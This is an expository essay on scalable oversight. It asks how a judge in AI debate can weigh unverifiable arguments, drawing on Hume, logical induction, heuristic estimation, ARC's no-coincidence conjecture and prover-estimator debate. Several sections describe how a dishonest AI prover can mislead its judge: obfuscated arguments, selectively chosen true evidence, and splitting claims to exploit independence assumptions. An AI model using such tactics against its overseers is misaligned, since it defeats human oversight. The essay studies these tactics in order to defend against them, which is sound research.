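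*Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) quantifies the modern version of the worry. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain one. The judge's checking is also fallible. A judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred will report about ten errors in a sound argument with 1,024 leaves, and about eleven if one leaf is false. Even a judge with time to read the whole argument would therefore need a second, independent check of each reported error. Hume thought the layout of the merchants' accounts provided roughly this kind of check.

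Mathematicians may be so confident of long proofs because many routes can support the same claim. The same 2020 study examined networks of machine-aided proofs and found that the number of distinct routes between two claims grows as any single route gets weaker. Under its model of how people form beliefs, confidence can jump from uncertainty to near-certainty at realistic error rates. People in the model reason backwards as well as forwards, so a premise becomes more credible when it explains a conclusion they already accept. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) explains in Bayesian terms why more routes help. It treats a claim as true if the mathematicians of the far future will accept it, and defines a proof path as a set of statements that they are more likely to accept if they accept the claim than if they reject it. Each new path multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by a factor greater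 than 1. For example, three paths with a factor of 2 each would raise a credence of 50% to about 89%.

Hume took the worry much further, arguing that once we have estimated how reliable our reasoning is, we should doubt that estimate, then doubt our assessment of that estimate, and so on. Each new doubt lowers our confidence, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability". If he were right, a judge who took their own fallibility seriously would end up with no opinion about any argument, whatever its length.

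*Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (Millican 2018) sets out the standard reply, which goes back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid. Suppose I have solved a quadratic equation, and my record suggests I get such equations right 95% of the time. If I recheck my record and find that the figure should have been 97%, I should become more confident of my solution, even though the second check was itself fallible. Hume seems to have assumed that a judgement is right only if every check on it is right, so that each extra check lowers the probability. But a check that supports an earlier judgement is more like another witness, whose testimony adds support even if it is only slightly more reliable than chance.

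Millican's own objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to follow the regress. Doubting an estimate is useful if one has a record of past estimates. Someone whose estimates have always been three points too high should correct 95% to 92%, and pay up to $80 for the insurance. Two or three levels up the regress, there are no records on which to base further corrections.

There is also a mistake in the usual way of putting Hume's regress into numbers. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, describe a mathematician called Maurice who has added up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and got 500,500. If Maurice gives each level of his self-assessment 90% and multiplies, his credence goes from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.729 and on towards zero. This leaves out the cases in which his self-assessment is wrong and the sum is right anyway, perhaps because two slips cancelled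 out. Suppose that each judgement has a 90% chance of being right if the one above it is right, and 50% if it isn't. The second level then gives

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86,

the third gives 0.844, and the limit is 5/6. Each further doubt matters less than the one before.

Not everyone accepts these corrections as criticisms of Hume. *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* defends the reading that he was describing how chains of ideas lose their hold on the mind, not assigning numbers to propositions. That may well be right, but a judge who has to put a number on a conclusion still needs the corrected calculation. A flaw in an argument removes the support that the argument gave, but the conclusion may still be true. If a seven-hundred-step proof has an even chance of having failed, and its conclusion would be true half the time even then, the conclusion deserves a credence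 of 75%.

### Whether a false claim would have looked the same

Hume's mathematicians and merchants were trying to get the right answer. A prover in a debate may be trying to win. The recipe that Barnes and Christiano give for obfuscated arguments starts from an answer that "may or may not be true", and the rest of the recipe is the same in both cases. This changes what the judge can learn from being shown an argument. Let E be the fact that the prover has produced a convincing argument for a claim. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is

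P(true | E) / P(false | E) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(E | true) / P(E | false)].

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*. If the prover can produce an equally convincing argument whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the judge's credence should stay where it was. Suppose a prover can find a convincing argument for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Seeing such an argument should raise the judge's credence from 50% to 51.4%. If the prover could do this for only 5% of false claims, the same argument should raise it to 95%. So the judge can't tell how strong the evidence is from the argument alone, because that depends on what the prover could have written if the claim were false.

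The starting figure of 50% in the spot-check calculation therefore has to be the judge's credence after allowing for all this. Selection can also affect the tests. If Alice knows where the flaw is and can choose which leaves the judge tests, she will avoid it, and 512 clean tests will leave the credence at 50%. With an obfuscated argument, she doesn't know where the flaw is, so letting her choose does no extra harm. Extra proof paths likewise add no evidence if one prover supplies all of them and could have supplied as many for the opposite claim.

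Bob's silence is also evidence. Suppose he finds a flaw with probability d when there is one, and never raises a false alarm. If he doesn't object, a judge who was 50% confident that the argument was correct should move to 1/(2 − d). This is about 91% for d = 0.9, but barely above 50% if Bob can do no better than guess one leaf out of 1,024. In their 2019 rules, Barnes and colleagues had the judge assume that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw, which amounts to setting d = 1.

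Barnes and colleagues also told judges how to interpret objections that a debater had conceded or never made, and they were fairly sure that their instructions were wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The opponent should challenge it only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding. How much a judge should infer from a concession depends on the debaters' strategies, which depend in turn on how much they expect the judge to infer. Barnes and colleagues did not resolve this circularity.

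### Ignoring arguments one cannot check

If false claims come with arguments as convincing as those for true ones, one possible policy is to stop being moved by arguments. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends something close to this. A friend in business had complained to him that job applicants would not accept the conclusion of a valid argument if they disliked it. Alexander thought this refusal was a sensible defence for most people on most subjects. As a young man he had read books of crank history, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals, and found each convincing in turn. He eventually noticed that cranks with incompatible theories all convinced him equally. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that his being convinced was no evidence, and he went back to what he would have believed without reading any of them.

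Hume noticed that people do something like this unintentionally. An argument that would persuade them in history or politics has little effect in metaphysics, even when they understand it perfectly, because following it takes so much effort.

In the terms of the last section, ignoring arguments means setting every likelihood ratio to 1. How much accuracy this loses depends on the actual ratio. Suppose a judge faces 1,000 claims, half of them true, and a prover can argue convincingly for 475 of the 500 true ones. A judge who ignores arguments cannot tell the claims apart, so they will judge about 500 correctly. If the prover can also argue convincingly for 450 of the false claims, a judge who believes every convincing argument will judge 525 correctly. Ignoring arguments then loses only about 25 correct judgments and prevents 450 false beliefs. If the prover can argue convincingly for only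 25 false claims, the believing judge will judge 950 correctly, and ignoring arguments loses about 450 correct judgments.

Wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one may also do different amounts of harm. In the first case, rejecting all the claims is better if accepting a false one does even 6% more harm than accepting a true one does good. In the second, the harm would have to be more than nineteen times the good. So Alexander's policy suits a reader of crank history, who loses little by staying with the textbooks, better than it suits an overseer. Someone who consults a stronger reasoner usually does so because their own prior isn't good enough, and under this policy they would still act on that prior after a correct warning that they couldn't check. People also tend to apply the policy only when they dislike an argument's conclusion, which makes their beliefs worse than always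 or never applying it would.

A judge could try to measure the ratio instead of assuming it, by asking the prover to argue for claims already known to be true or false and counting how often its arguments for the false ones are convincing. The physics debates were in effect a small test of this. The count is useful only to the extent that the test claims resemble the questions the judge cares about. A prover that can't yet argue convincingly for a false answer about icebergs may find it easy to do so in a subject where nobody knows the answer, and where the judge therefore has no known cases to count.

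## The view that judges need a theory of logical uncertainty

Suppose a judge has no cases with known answers to count, but still reports a 90% chance that Alice's million-step argument is sound. It is hard to say what would make that number right. A weather forecaster's 90% is right if it rains on nine in ten of the days with that forecast, but the judge may never learn which of the arguments rated at 90% were sound. The judge also can't aim for the credence of an ideal reasoner, who would have finished the deduction and answered 0 or 1.

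Some researchers conclude that judges need a theory of logical uncertainty, a standard for good credences that allows for limited computing power. A judge cannot avoid having credences, because accepting a claim, rejecting it and postponing the decision all involve acting on one. And if the verdict serves as a reward in training, the AI learns to satisfy any systematic errors in the judge's credences.

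The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that they were tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed bound. Probability theory doesn't determine how large the increase should be, because the theory assumes logical omniscience.

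A judge has the same problem whenever Alice proves part of what she claims. Alice may say the partial result should raise the judge's confidence from 50% to 90%, while Bob says it should make almost no difference. A scoring rule can settle this only once somebody knows the truth, and for most leaves nobody will ever know it. Without some other standard, "there is probably no flaw" only describes how the judge feels, and another judge who feels differently isn't mistaken.

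### Credences that change with thought

The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1950 that fully coherent credences require logical omniscience, and he proposed a weaker kind of coherence for reasoners who lack it. In later work he used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. Computer chess was his main example. A program's estimate of the probability that White is winning changes as it searches, although the position stays the same and already determines the answer.

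Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) addressed the Dutch book argument, the best-known argument that credences must obey the probability laws. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, and anyone whose credences break the laws will consider every bet in some Dutch book fair. Suppose somebody pays ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if a remote digit of pi is a 7, and the digit is in fact a 4. That bet loses in every possible world, so by the usual standard the buyer is irrational. Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. The buyer doesn't know that the digit isn't a 7, so the purchase doesn't show irrationality, even if a bookmaker who has computed the digit can profit from it.

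In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, Haim Gaifman (2004) required coherence only among the limited set of sentences a reasoner is considering, given the deductions the reasoner can carry out. The reasoner's probabilities can then change as they consider new sentences and make new deductions.

These proposals allow a reasonable person to have a credence of one-tenth in a claim about a digit of pi, but they give much less guidance on which credence to have. One judge may give Alice's argument 90% and another 10%, and both meet Hacking's standard as long as neither has noticed an inconsistency in their own views.

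### How logical induction works

Logical induction also deals with how credences perform over time. A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns credences to the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises them every day. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each credence as the price of a share in the sentence. The share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the credence is 30%, anyone may buy or sell shares for 30 cents that day.

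A second program, the *deductive process*, slowly proves theorems and adds them to a list. The logical inductor must assign probabilities to sentences long before they appear on the list.

The *traders* are algorithms that try to profit from bad prices. Each one reads the day's prices and places orders to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, under the rules of propositional logic, with the theorems proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit over time while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it.

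The digits of pi give an example of what this rules out. About a tenth of them are 7s. Suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, and a trader can afford to lose $7. The trader picks ten digits that the deductive process hasn't reached and sells one share on each, collecting $3. If all ten turn out to be 7s, it pays out $10 and loses $7 overall. More typically, one of them is a 7, and the trader is $2 ahead once the deductive process has computed the digits. It can keep repeating this, with stakes small enough to survive an unlucky batch, and its winnings will grow without limit if the price stays at 30 cents.

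A market that satisfies the criterion therefore can't keep charging 30 cents. If no efficient algorithm can find a pattern in the digits, the price must approach 10 cents, even for digits nobody has computed yet. That price corresponds to the credence of one-tenth that standard probability theory could not allow.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee about provable sentences. Suppose that an efficient algorithm writes out one theorem a day, forever. The day's price for each new theorem must approach $1, even if the proofs get longer so quickly that the deductive process falls further and further behind. If these prices kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy at those prices, wait for the proofs and gain at least a cent a share. For example, if a program only produces outputs in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this without anyone running the program on every input.

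Prices also have to converge, because if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and they are 0 or 1 only for sentences that the axioms refute or prove.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program meeting the criterion exists for any deductive process, and they show how to build one. Their algorithm looks for prices at which the traders, taken together, have nothing to gain by trading. Suppose that one trader buys 10 × (0.60 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, and sells when that number is negative. It doesn't trade at 60 cents. A second trader uses 0.40 in place of 0.60, so it doesn't trade at 40 cents. When both are present, their orders cancel at 50 cents. The algorithm combines traders in this way and adds more every day. Each trader's orders have to change continuously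 with the price, since otherwise there might be no prices that leave the combination with nothing to gain.

Defenders of the criterion can point to how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being immune to Dutch books in practice. Ten more follow, including calibration and trust in one's own future beliefs. Gaifman proposed one of the others in 1964, that confidence in a universal claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances hold. No computable method can satisfy this and also be coherent in the limit, so no algorithm could have all seventeen.

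### What the guarantees give a judge today

Almost all of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could replace its first million days of prices with random numbers and it would still meet the criterion. A judge who consulted it tomorrow about one argument would therefore have no assurance that the price was informative.

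The criterion therefore doesn't give "probably no flaw" an agreed meaning on any particular day, because two logical inductors can assign the same conclusion probabilities of 90% and 10%. They must eventually agree about sentences that the axioms prove or disprove, but the theory puts no limit on how long that takes. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, reaches a similar result. He models fair bets on unproved mathematical statements and connects the model with Doron Zeilberger's idea of semi-rigorous proofs, in which mathematicians would publish a claim with a probability attached when a full proof cost too much. MacFie comments that such probabilities would be inherently subjective.

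The known algorithm is also slow. It uses its resources inefficiently and cannot decide which sentences deserve more computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It further requires a deductive process that eventually settles sentences. A formal proof system does this for arithmetic, but nothing similar will ever certify that a passage in a contract is fair, and debate was meant for steps of that kind.

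Suppose the judge nevertheless has a logical inductor that has already run for long enough. If Alice's false arguments always have one bad leaf in 1,024 and no efficient algorithm can pick it out, good prices for the leaves are about 99.9 cents each, but Bob already knew those odds. The judge needs a price for the conclusion, which the market could base on Alice's record if the deductive process had settled enough of her earlier conclusions. But this is the method of counting known cases again, and it works only if those cases exist. Alice may also be stronger than any of the traders. The theorem about series of sentences applies when an efficient algorithm generates the series, and Alice need not choose her claims that way.

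I think the criterion is defensible as a definition of good reasoning, even if nobody intended the algorithm to be run. Bayesian probability theory is also impossible to follow exactly, and it has still taught people a lot about how to weigh evidence. But the criterion doesn't limit the error in a judge's credence about a single argument, which is what the judge needs when an opponent may have chosen that argument because the judge will get its probability wrong.

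### Evidence chosen by a speaker

A clever speaker can mislead a judge without saying anything false. Suppose the judge gives 50% credence to a true statement A and to an unrelated statement B. Alice proves that A implies B, which rules out the case where A is true and B is false. A is true in only one of the three remaining cases, which are equally likely, so the judge's credence in A falls to one-third and the odds on A halve. If Alice does this with ten such statements, the odds on A fall to 1 to 1,024.

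Alice can do all this honestly, in a sense, if she knows the ten statements are true, since anything implies a true statement. She proves each one in private and announces only the implication. If she had announced B itself, the judge's credence in A would have returned to 50%.

Abram Demski had studied this kind of manipulation under the name "trolling". He showed that a speaker can drive a simple Bayesian reasoner's credence in a statement up and down as often as the speaker likes by choosing the order in which to present true theorems. Sam Eisenstat later found a way of assigning and revising credences that prevents this. A logical inductor also has some protection, because its prices converge whatever order the deductive process proves things in, but this only limits what a speaker can do in the long run.

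The standard Bayesian remedy is to take account of how the speaker chooses. A listener who hears X should update on the fact that the speaker said X, and so has to reason about why the speaker said it and not something else. Demski (2020) argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that this can be impossible even when the speaker is honest and easy to predict. He considered a listener with four modest properties:

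- For any set of statements that a program could list, the listener thinks that the speaker might be listing that set.
- The listener believes that whatever the speaker says is true.
- The listener's credences in a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program could compute the listener's credences.

No listener can have all four properties. Suppose the speaker starts listing theorems of arithmetic. After enough of them, the listener becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually list every theorem. Since the listener trusts the speaker, it must already give every theorem a credence above 50%. By the third property, it must give every statement that arithmetic refutes a credence below 50%. A program could then separate theorems from refutable statements by checking the listener's credences, but logicians have proved that no program can do this.

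The result is surprising because the listener may have a perfect model of the speaker and be able to predict each remark. The trouble comes from what the model implies about remarks the speaker hasn't made yet. A little distrust doesn't help, because a listener who is 90% sure that the speaker will list every theorem, and 95% sure that everything the speaker says is true, must still give every theorem a probability of at least 85%.

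A judge might still do well enough in practice with credences that slightly break one of the theorem's conditions. But the theorem gives reason to doubt that a judge could handle a selective prover just by applying Bayes' theorem more carefully. The earlier advice to ask what a prover could have written if the claim were false is correct, but no program can follow it perfectly in every case.

### The presumption of independence

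A second candidate theory starts from the way mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, observe that many such estimates use a single assumption. If we know the chance of A and the chance of B but not how they are related, we multiply the two to estimate the chance of both, and we revise the estimate when somebody notices a relation. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the same principle in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues want to turn it into a formal system.

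The first example is estimating the number of twin prime pairs below a million. The prime number theorem implies that a number near x has about a 1/ln x chance of being prime. If we assume that whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, the chance that both are prime is 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over all x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

But the two numbers are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, so it is twice as likely to be prime and the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that 3 divides neither would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The true chance is 1/3, because 3 always divides exactly one of x, x + 2 and x + 4, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime requires a smaller correction of the same kind.

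| Relations taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Division by 2 | 12,490 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| Division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,540 |
| Division by every prime | 8,250 |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is only about 1% too high, although no step in the reasoning proves anything about how many twin primes there are.

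The first correction, about odd numbers, made the estimate worse, moving it from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good, because a valid argument can remove one of two errors that had been cancelling out. This is a problem for a judge, since a prover who wants a high estimate can make the argument about odd numbers and leave out any further corrections.

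They also give an example in which the presumption fails completely. If we estimate the number of pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime, we first get the same figure as for twin primes, and conclude with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. Then we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. We reached the probability of 1 by allowing for bad luck in how the primes happen to fall, but not for the chance that we had overlooked a relation. A judge worried about a hidden flaw mostly wants to know how likely such an oversight is.

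To make the method formal, Christiano and colleagues compare it with checking proofs. A proof checker reads a statement and a supposed proof, and has no opinion if the proof fails. A *heuristic estimator* would read a statement and a set of arguments and always return a best guess. It has to accept several arguments at once because any of them may overturn what another suggested. They want such an estimator to have six properties:

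- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that once somebody proves that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate can't be negative.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- It multiplies its estimates for two quantities when nothing in the arguments suggests that they are related.

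An estimator can give badly inconsistent probabilities even if it follows a natural-looking rule, such as always taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and their definitions are too complicated for anyone to prove more. Exactly one of the four combinations of values must occur, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but the midpoint rule gives each combination a probability of one-half, for a total of 2.

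In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, but they had evidence that the informal method applies to many open problems. They sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal system they can't rule out their own bias or say how often an equally convincing argument could be made for a false statement. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), notes that arguments of this type are common, from Erdős and Ulam on Fermat's last theorem to work on Conway's game of life, but few people have tried to formalise the rules behind them.

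### How an obfuscated argument uses the presumption

Alice can exploit the presumption of independence by splitting a statement S, as before, into P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S. If the judge gives S a credence of 10% and the unrelated statement P 50%, the judge should give each of the two claims 55%, because exactly one of them is false if S is false, and it is equally likely to be either. If the judge treats them as independent, the chance that both are true is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. But both are true exactly when S is true, so the judge has tripled the credence in S without learning anything about it. Splitting every claim again raises that credence to 36%, and after ten rounds it is 41%. The same error produced the 37% for a conclusion that Bob knew to be false.

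An estimator with the six properties could avoid this particular trap. Bob can prove in a few lines of logic that the two claims together are equivalent to S, and the estimates for the pair and for S then have to agree. He can win the argument about RSA-2048 in a similar way, because the proof that the number is composite overrides any estimate based on intervals. So the theory distinguishes a complete proof from a series of plausible steps even when both debaters sound equally sure, which the judge in those debates had trouble doing.

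Arguments about the physical world are harder. Suppose Alice says a dam is safe because a flood would require two gates to jam at once, and each jams 1% of the time. Under the presumption of independence, the risk is one in 10,000. Bob has good reason to think it is closer to one in 100. He has seen many dams of this type and suspects that whatever jams one gate usually jams the other, but he can't identify the common cause. The estimator revises its answer only when somebody gives it an argument relating the two gates, so the answer stays at one in 10,000.

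Under the presumption of independence, whoever thinks two things are related has to show it, and in an obfuscated argument nobody can find the relation that matters. Christiano and colleagues hope estimates will become reasonable once the debaters point out all the relevant considerations, which is much like assuming that Bob always finds the false leaf. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol takes its probabilities from an opposing AI instead of a fixed formula, and this changes what Bob has to find.

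The judge also cannot solve the problem by assuming the worst and adding up the uncertainties of all the steps, because almost no long honest argument would pass. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is whether any estimator can accept good uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious arguments.

### Whether surprising facts have reasons

The presumption would be safer if every important relation had a short explanation that somebody could find. Eric Neyman states a conjecture of this kind in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded. He starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 3s made up 11% of pi's digits instead of 10%, Gowers would expect an explanation, though perhaps not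 a proof.

Neyman makes this precise for *reversible circuits*, which turn each string of bits into another string of the same length and never send two inputs to the same output. In a circuit on 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do produce none, such as one that flips every bit. The reason is easy to see from the circuit, since an input ending in ten zeros always gives an output ending in ten ones.

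The general version uses 3n bits and strings ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice as input. For every circuit with the surprising property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice serves as an explanation, and the program resembles a less strict proof checker.

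Those lower standards are essential because, as Neyman notes, replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of that.

They also limit what a judge could do with such a program. Neyman describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. The expected number of relevant coincidences is then about one, so the circuit has the surprising property with a chance of roughly 37%. Because the program has to accept every circuit that has the property, it should accept when the advice points out that the first n bits don't change. It will then also accept the majority of circuits of this type, which lack the property. A judge who picked circuits at random would almost never meet one of these, but Alice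 chooses what to show the judge and could show only these. Soundness in proof theory covers whatever a prover tries, but this conjecture doesn't protect against a prover who selects the circuits.

The evidence for the conjecture is mostly indirect. Neyman reported that ARC had experimented with small reversible circuits, and that those generated to have the property had very obvious structure. That is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for hidden structure. Neyman also thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. ARC hopes to find a particular checking program that seems to work.

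Hilton, who works on the programme at ARC, suggests deciding whether something is outrageous by comparing how unlikely it is with how long it takes to describe. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance, and nobody should look for a reason. A judge could apply the same rule to a prover who has searched through many claims for one with striking evidence.

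Others have extended the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* derives arbitrarily stronger versions of it by adding one assumption. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes replacing random circuits with random neural networks. It proves that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over a normal distribution. Tanh, a common choice, meets both conditions, but the similarly common ReLU must first be shifted by a constant. This result brings the conjecture closer to the systems that ARC wants to explain, but it doesn't show that the explanations exist.

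ARC is interested in neural networks, not debates. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network does, which is surprising, and ARC wants a mechanical account of this that a program can use even if no person can read it. The forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes the conjecture as partly supporting the whole agenda, though by then ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while.

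The programme has since moved to a more concrete target. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the aim as predicting the distribution of a network's outputs from its structure, with a guarantee that the prediction is at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs. It estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on this. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, reports that methods that look inside a model beat simple sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights. Its working conjecture for these networks, the *matching sampling principle*, is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the system's structure can do at least as well.

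If ARC succeeds, a judge could replace some testing with analysis. But for obfuscated arguments, an estimator would have to do much better than sampling, since a hundred random checks on an argument with 1,024 leaves raised the judge's confidence only from 50% to 52.6%. The estimator would also have to work on arguments in ordinary language, which have no circuit or network structure to examine.

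## The view that debate rules can replace such a theory

Prover-estimator debate does not use a general method for estimating how likely an unchecked step is to be right. Instead, a second AI supplies the probabilities, and the rules give it a reason to make them good. Brown-Cohen and Irving designed the protocol with Georgios Piliouras and explain it in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The judge rules on one small claim at the end and otherwise only checks whether the probabilities are consistent, so the judge never needs to assign a probability to the rest of the argument.

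Brown-Cohen and Irving compare Bob to someone reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but it is hard to say where they are, and the author probably doesn't know either. The 2018 rules required Bob to point to a bug, while the new ones only require him to say how likely each part is to contain one.

### How a round works

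Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the claim is true. A random draw turns his probability into "true" or "false", and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
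3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks every subclaim true or false, and these answers imply that the original claim is true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she earns the implied value minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "too high", she earns the same amount with the opposite sign, and "about right" earns nothing.
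5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with a larger stake.
6. Once the claim is small enough, the judge rules on it directly, and the ruling replaces the random draw.

Each stake is a fixed multiple of the one before, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0. His probabilities for the subclaims are conditional, as in the revised rules for the physics debates, and together they imply that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a one-in-ten chance of being false.

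Any draw from Bob's probabilities includes one false subclaim, so it implies that the claim is false, which agrees with his earlier 0. Alice earns nothing in this round. She now has to pick a subclaim, and Bob puts each of them at 90%. If she says this is too low and the judge rules on the subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. If she splits the subclaim into ten more, Bob again divides the probability of a flaw equally, giving each piece a 1% chance of being false. In general, he gives each of q subclaims a 1/q chance of being false, then a 1/q² chance after the next split. Alice has hidden the flaw from both of them, but she can't expect to earn anything from it.

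If Bob treated the ten subclaims as independent, his numbers would imply a 35% chance that the whole claim is true. Alice could then say that his earlier 0 was too low and collect 35% of the stake on average.

### Estimates that Alice cannot beat

Each subclaim is either true or false, but Bob's 90% estimate works because Alice can't tell the difference. Brown-Cohen and Irving use a property called *indistinguishability*, which means that a given class of reasoners cannot tell Bob's estimates, on average, from the true answers.

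To define it, let h(x) be Bob's estimate for question x. A test f looks at the question, an answer and Bob's estimate, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if every test that Alice could compute satisfies

| E[f(x, true answer, h(x))] − E[f(x, answer drawn from h(x), h(x))] | < δ,

where E is the average over the questions that might come up.

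Suppose a fifth of all the claims contain the word "always" and get a probability of 70% from Bob, but only half of these are true. A test that outputs 1 for each true claim in this group and 0 for every other claim averages 0.10 on the real answers and 0.14 on answers drawn from Bob's estimates, so Bob fails for any δ up to 0.04. He has to lower his probability for claims of this kind, but he doesn't have to find out which of them are true.

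Alice's own reward is one of the tests, because she can compute her choice of subclaim and direction. Replacing the true answers with draws from Bob's estimates would therefore change her average reward in a round by less than δ. With those draws, betting that Bob was too high or too low would earn her nothing on average, so against the true answers she earns less than δ per round on average. Over a debate with d levels of splitting, her gains beyond the opening reward total at most about (2d + 1)δ.

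A logical inductor's prices have a similar property, since no efficient trader can exploit them. In the debate, Alice plays the role of the traders. Bob only has to withstand bets that she could think of. The theorem limits his average losses at a fixed level of effort, whereas almost all the guarantees for logical inductors concern the long run. But the standard is relative to Alice, so estimates that are good enough against one prover may be poor against a cleverer one.

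The proof that Bob can produce such estimates uses *online gradient descent*, a standard way of improving a guess by many small corrections. Bob starts by giving equal probability to every pattern of true and false subclaims. If some test can distinguish his estimates from the truth by δ or more, he shifts them a little in the direction the test indicates and rescales them so they remain probabilities. Then he looks for another such test.

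A general theorem about this method shows that he must run out of successful tests. With q subclaims there are 2^q patterns, and the number of corrections is at most a constant times 2^q/δ². The finished Bob is a program that applies these corrections in turn, using Alice's abilities to compute each test. Because the number of corrections is bounded, the program isn't too large.

Nobody can run this procedure, because checking whether a test succeeds requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a small enough Bob exists but not how to find him. The hope is that training will find something like him, since the payoffs penalize estimates that Alice can beat. Brown-Cohen and Irving call designing such a training setup the biggest empirical question.

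### What the theorem promises

The theorem also uses a number ρ, which measures how much errors in the subclaims can grow when they are combined into a conclusion. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, and the stake in the last round is 1. Let V be Alice's total payoff, d the number of levels, q the number of subclaims in each split, and n the length of the question.

*Completeness* concerns an Alice who can answer the question and all the subclaims correctly, and whose argument is stable in a sense defined below. If both conditions hold on all but a fraction γ of questions, she has a strategy that earns, on all but a fraction 2γ of them,

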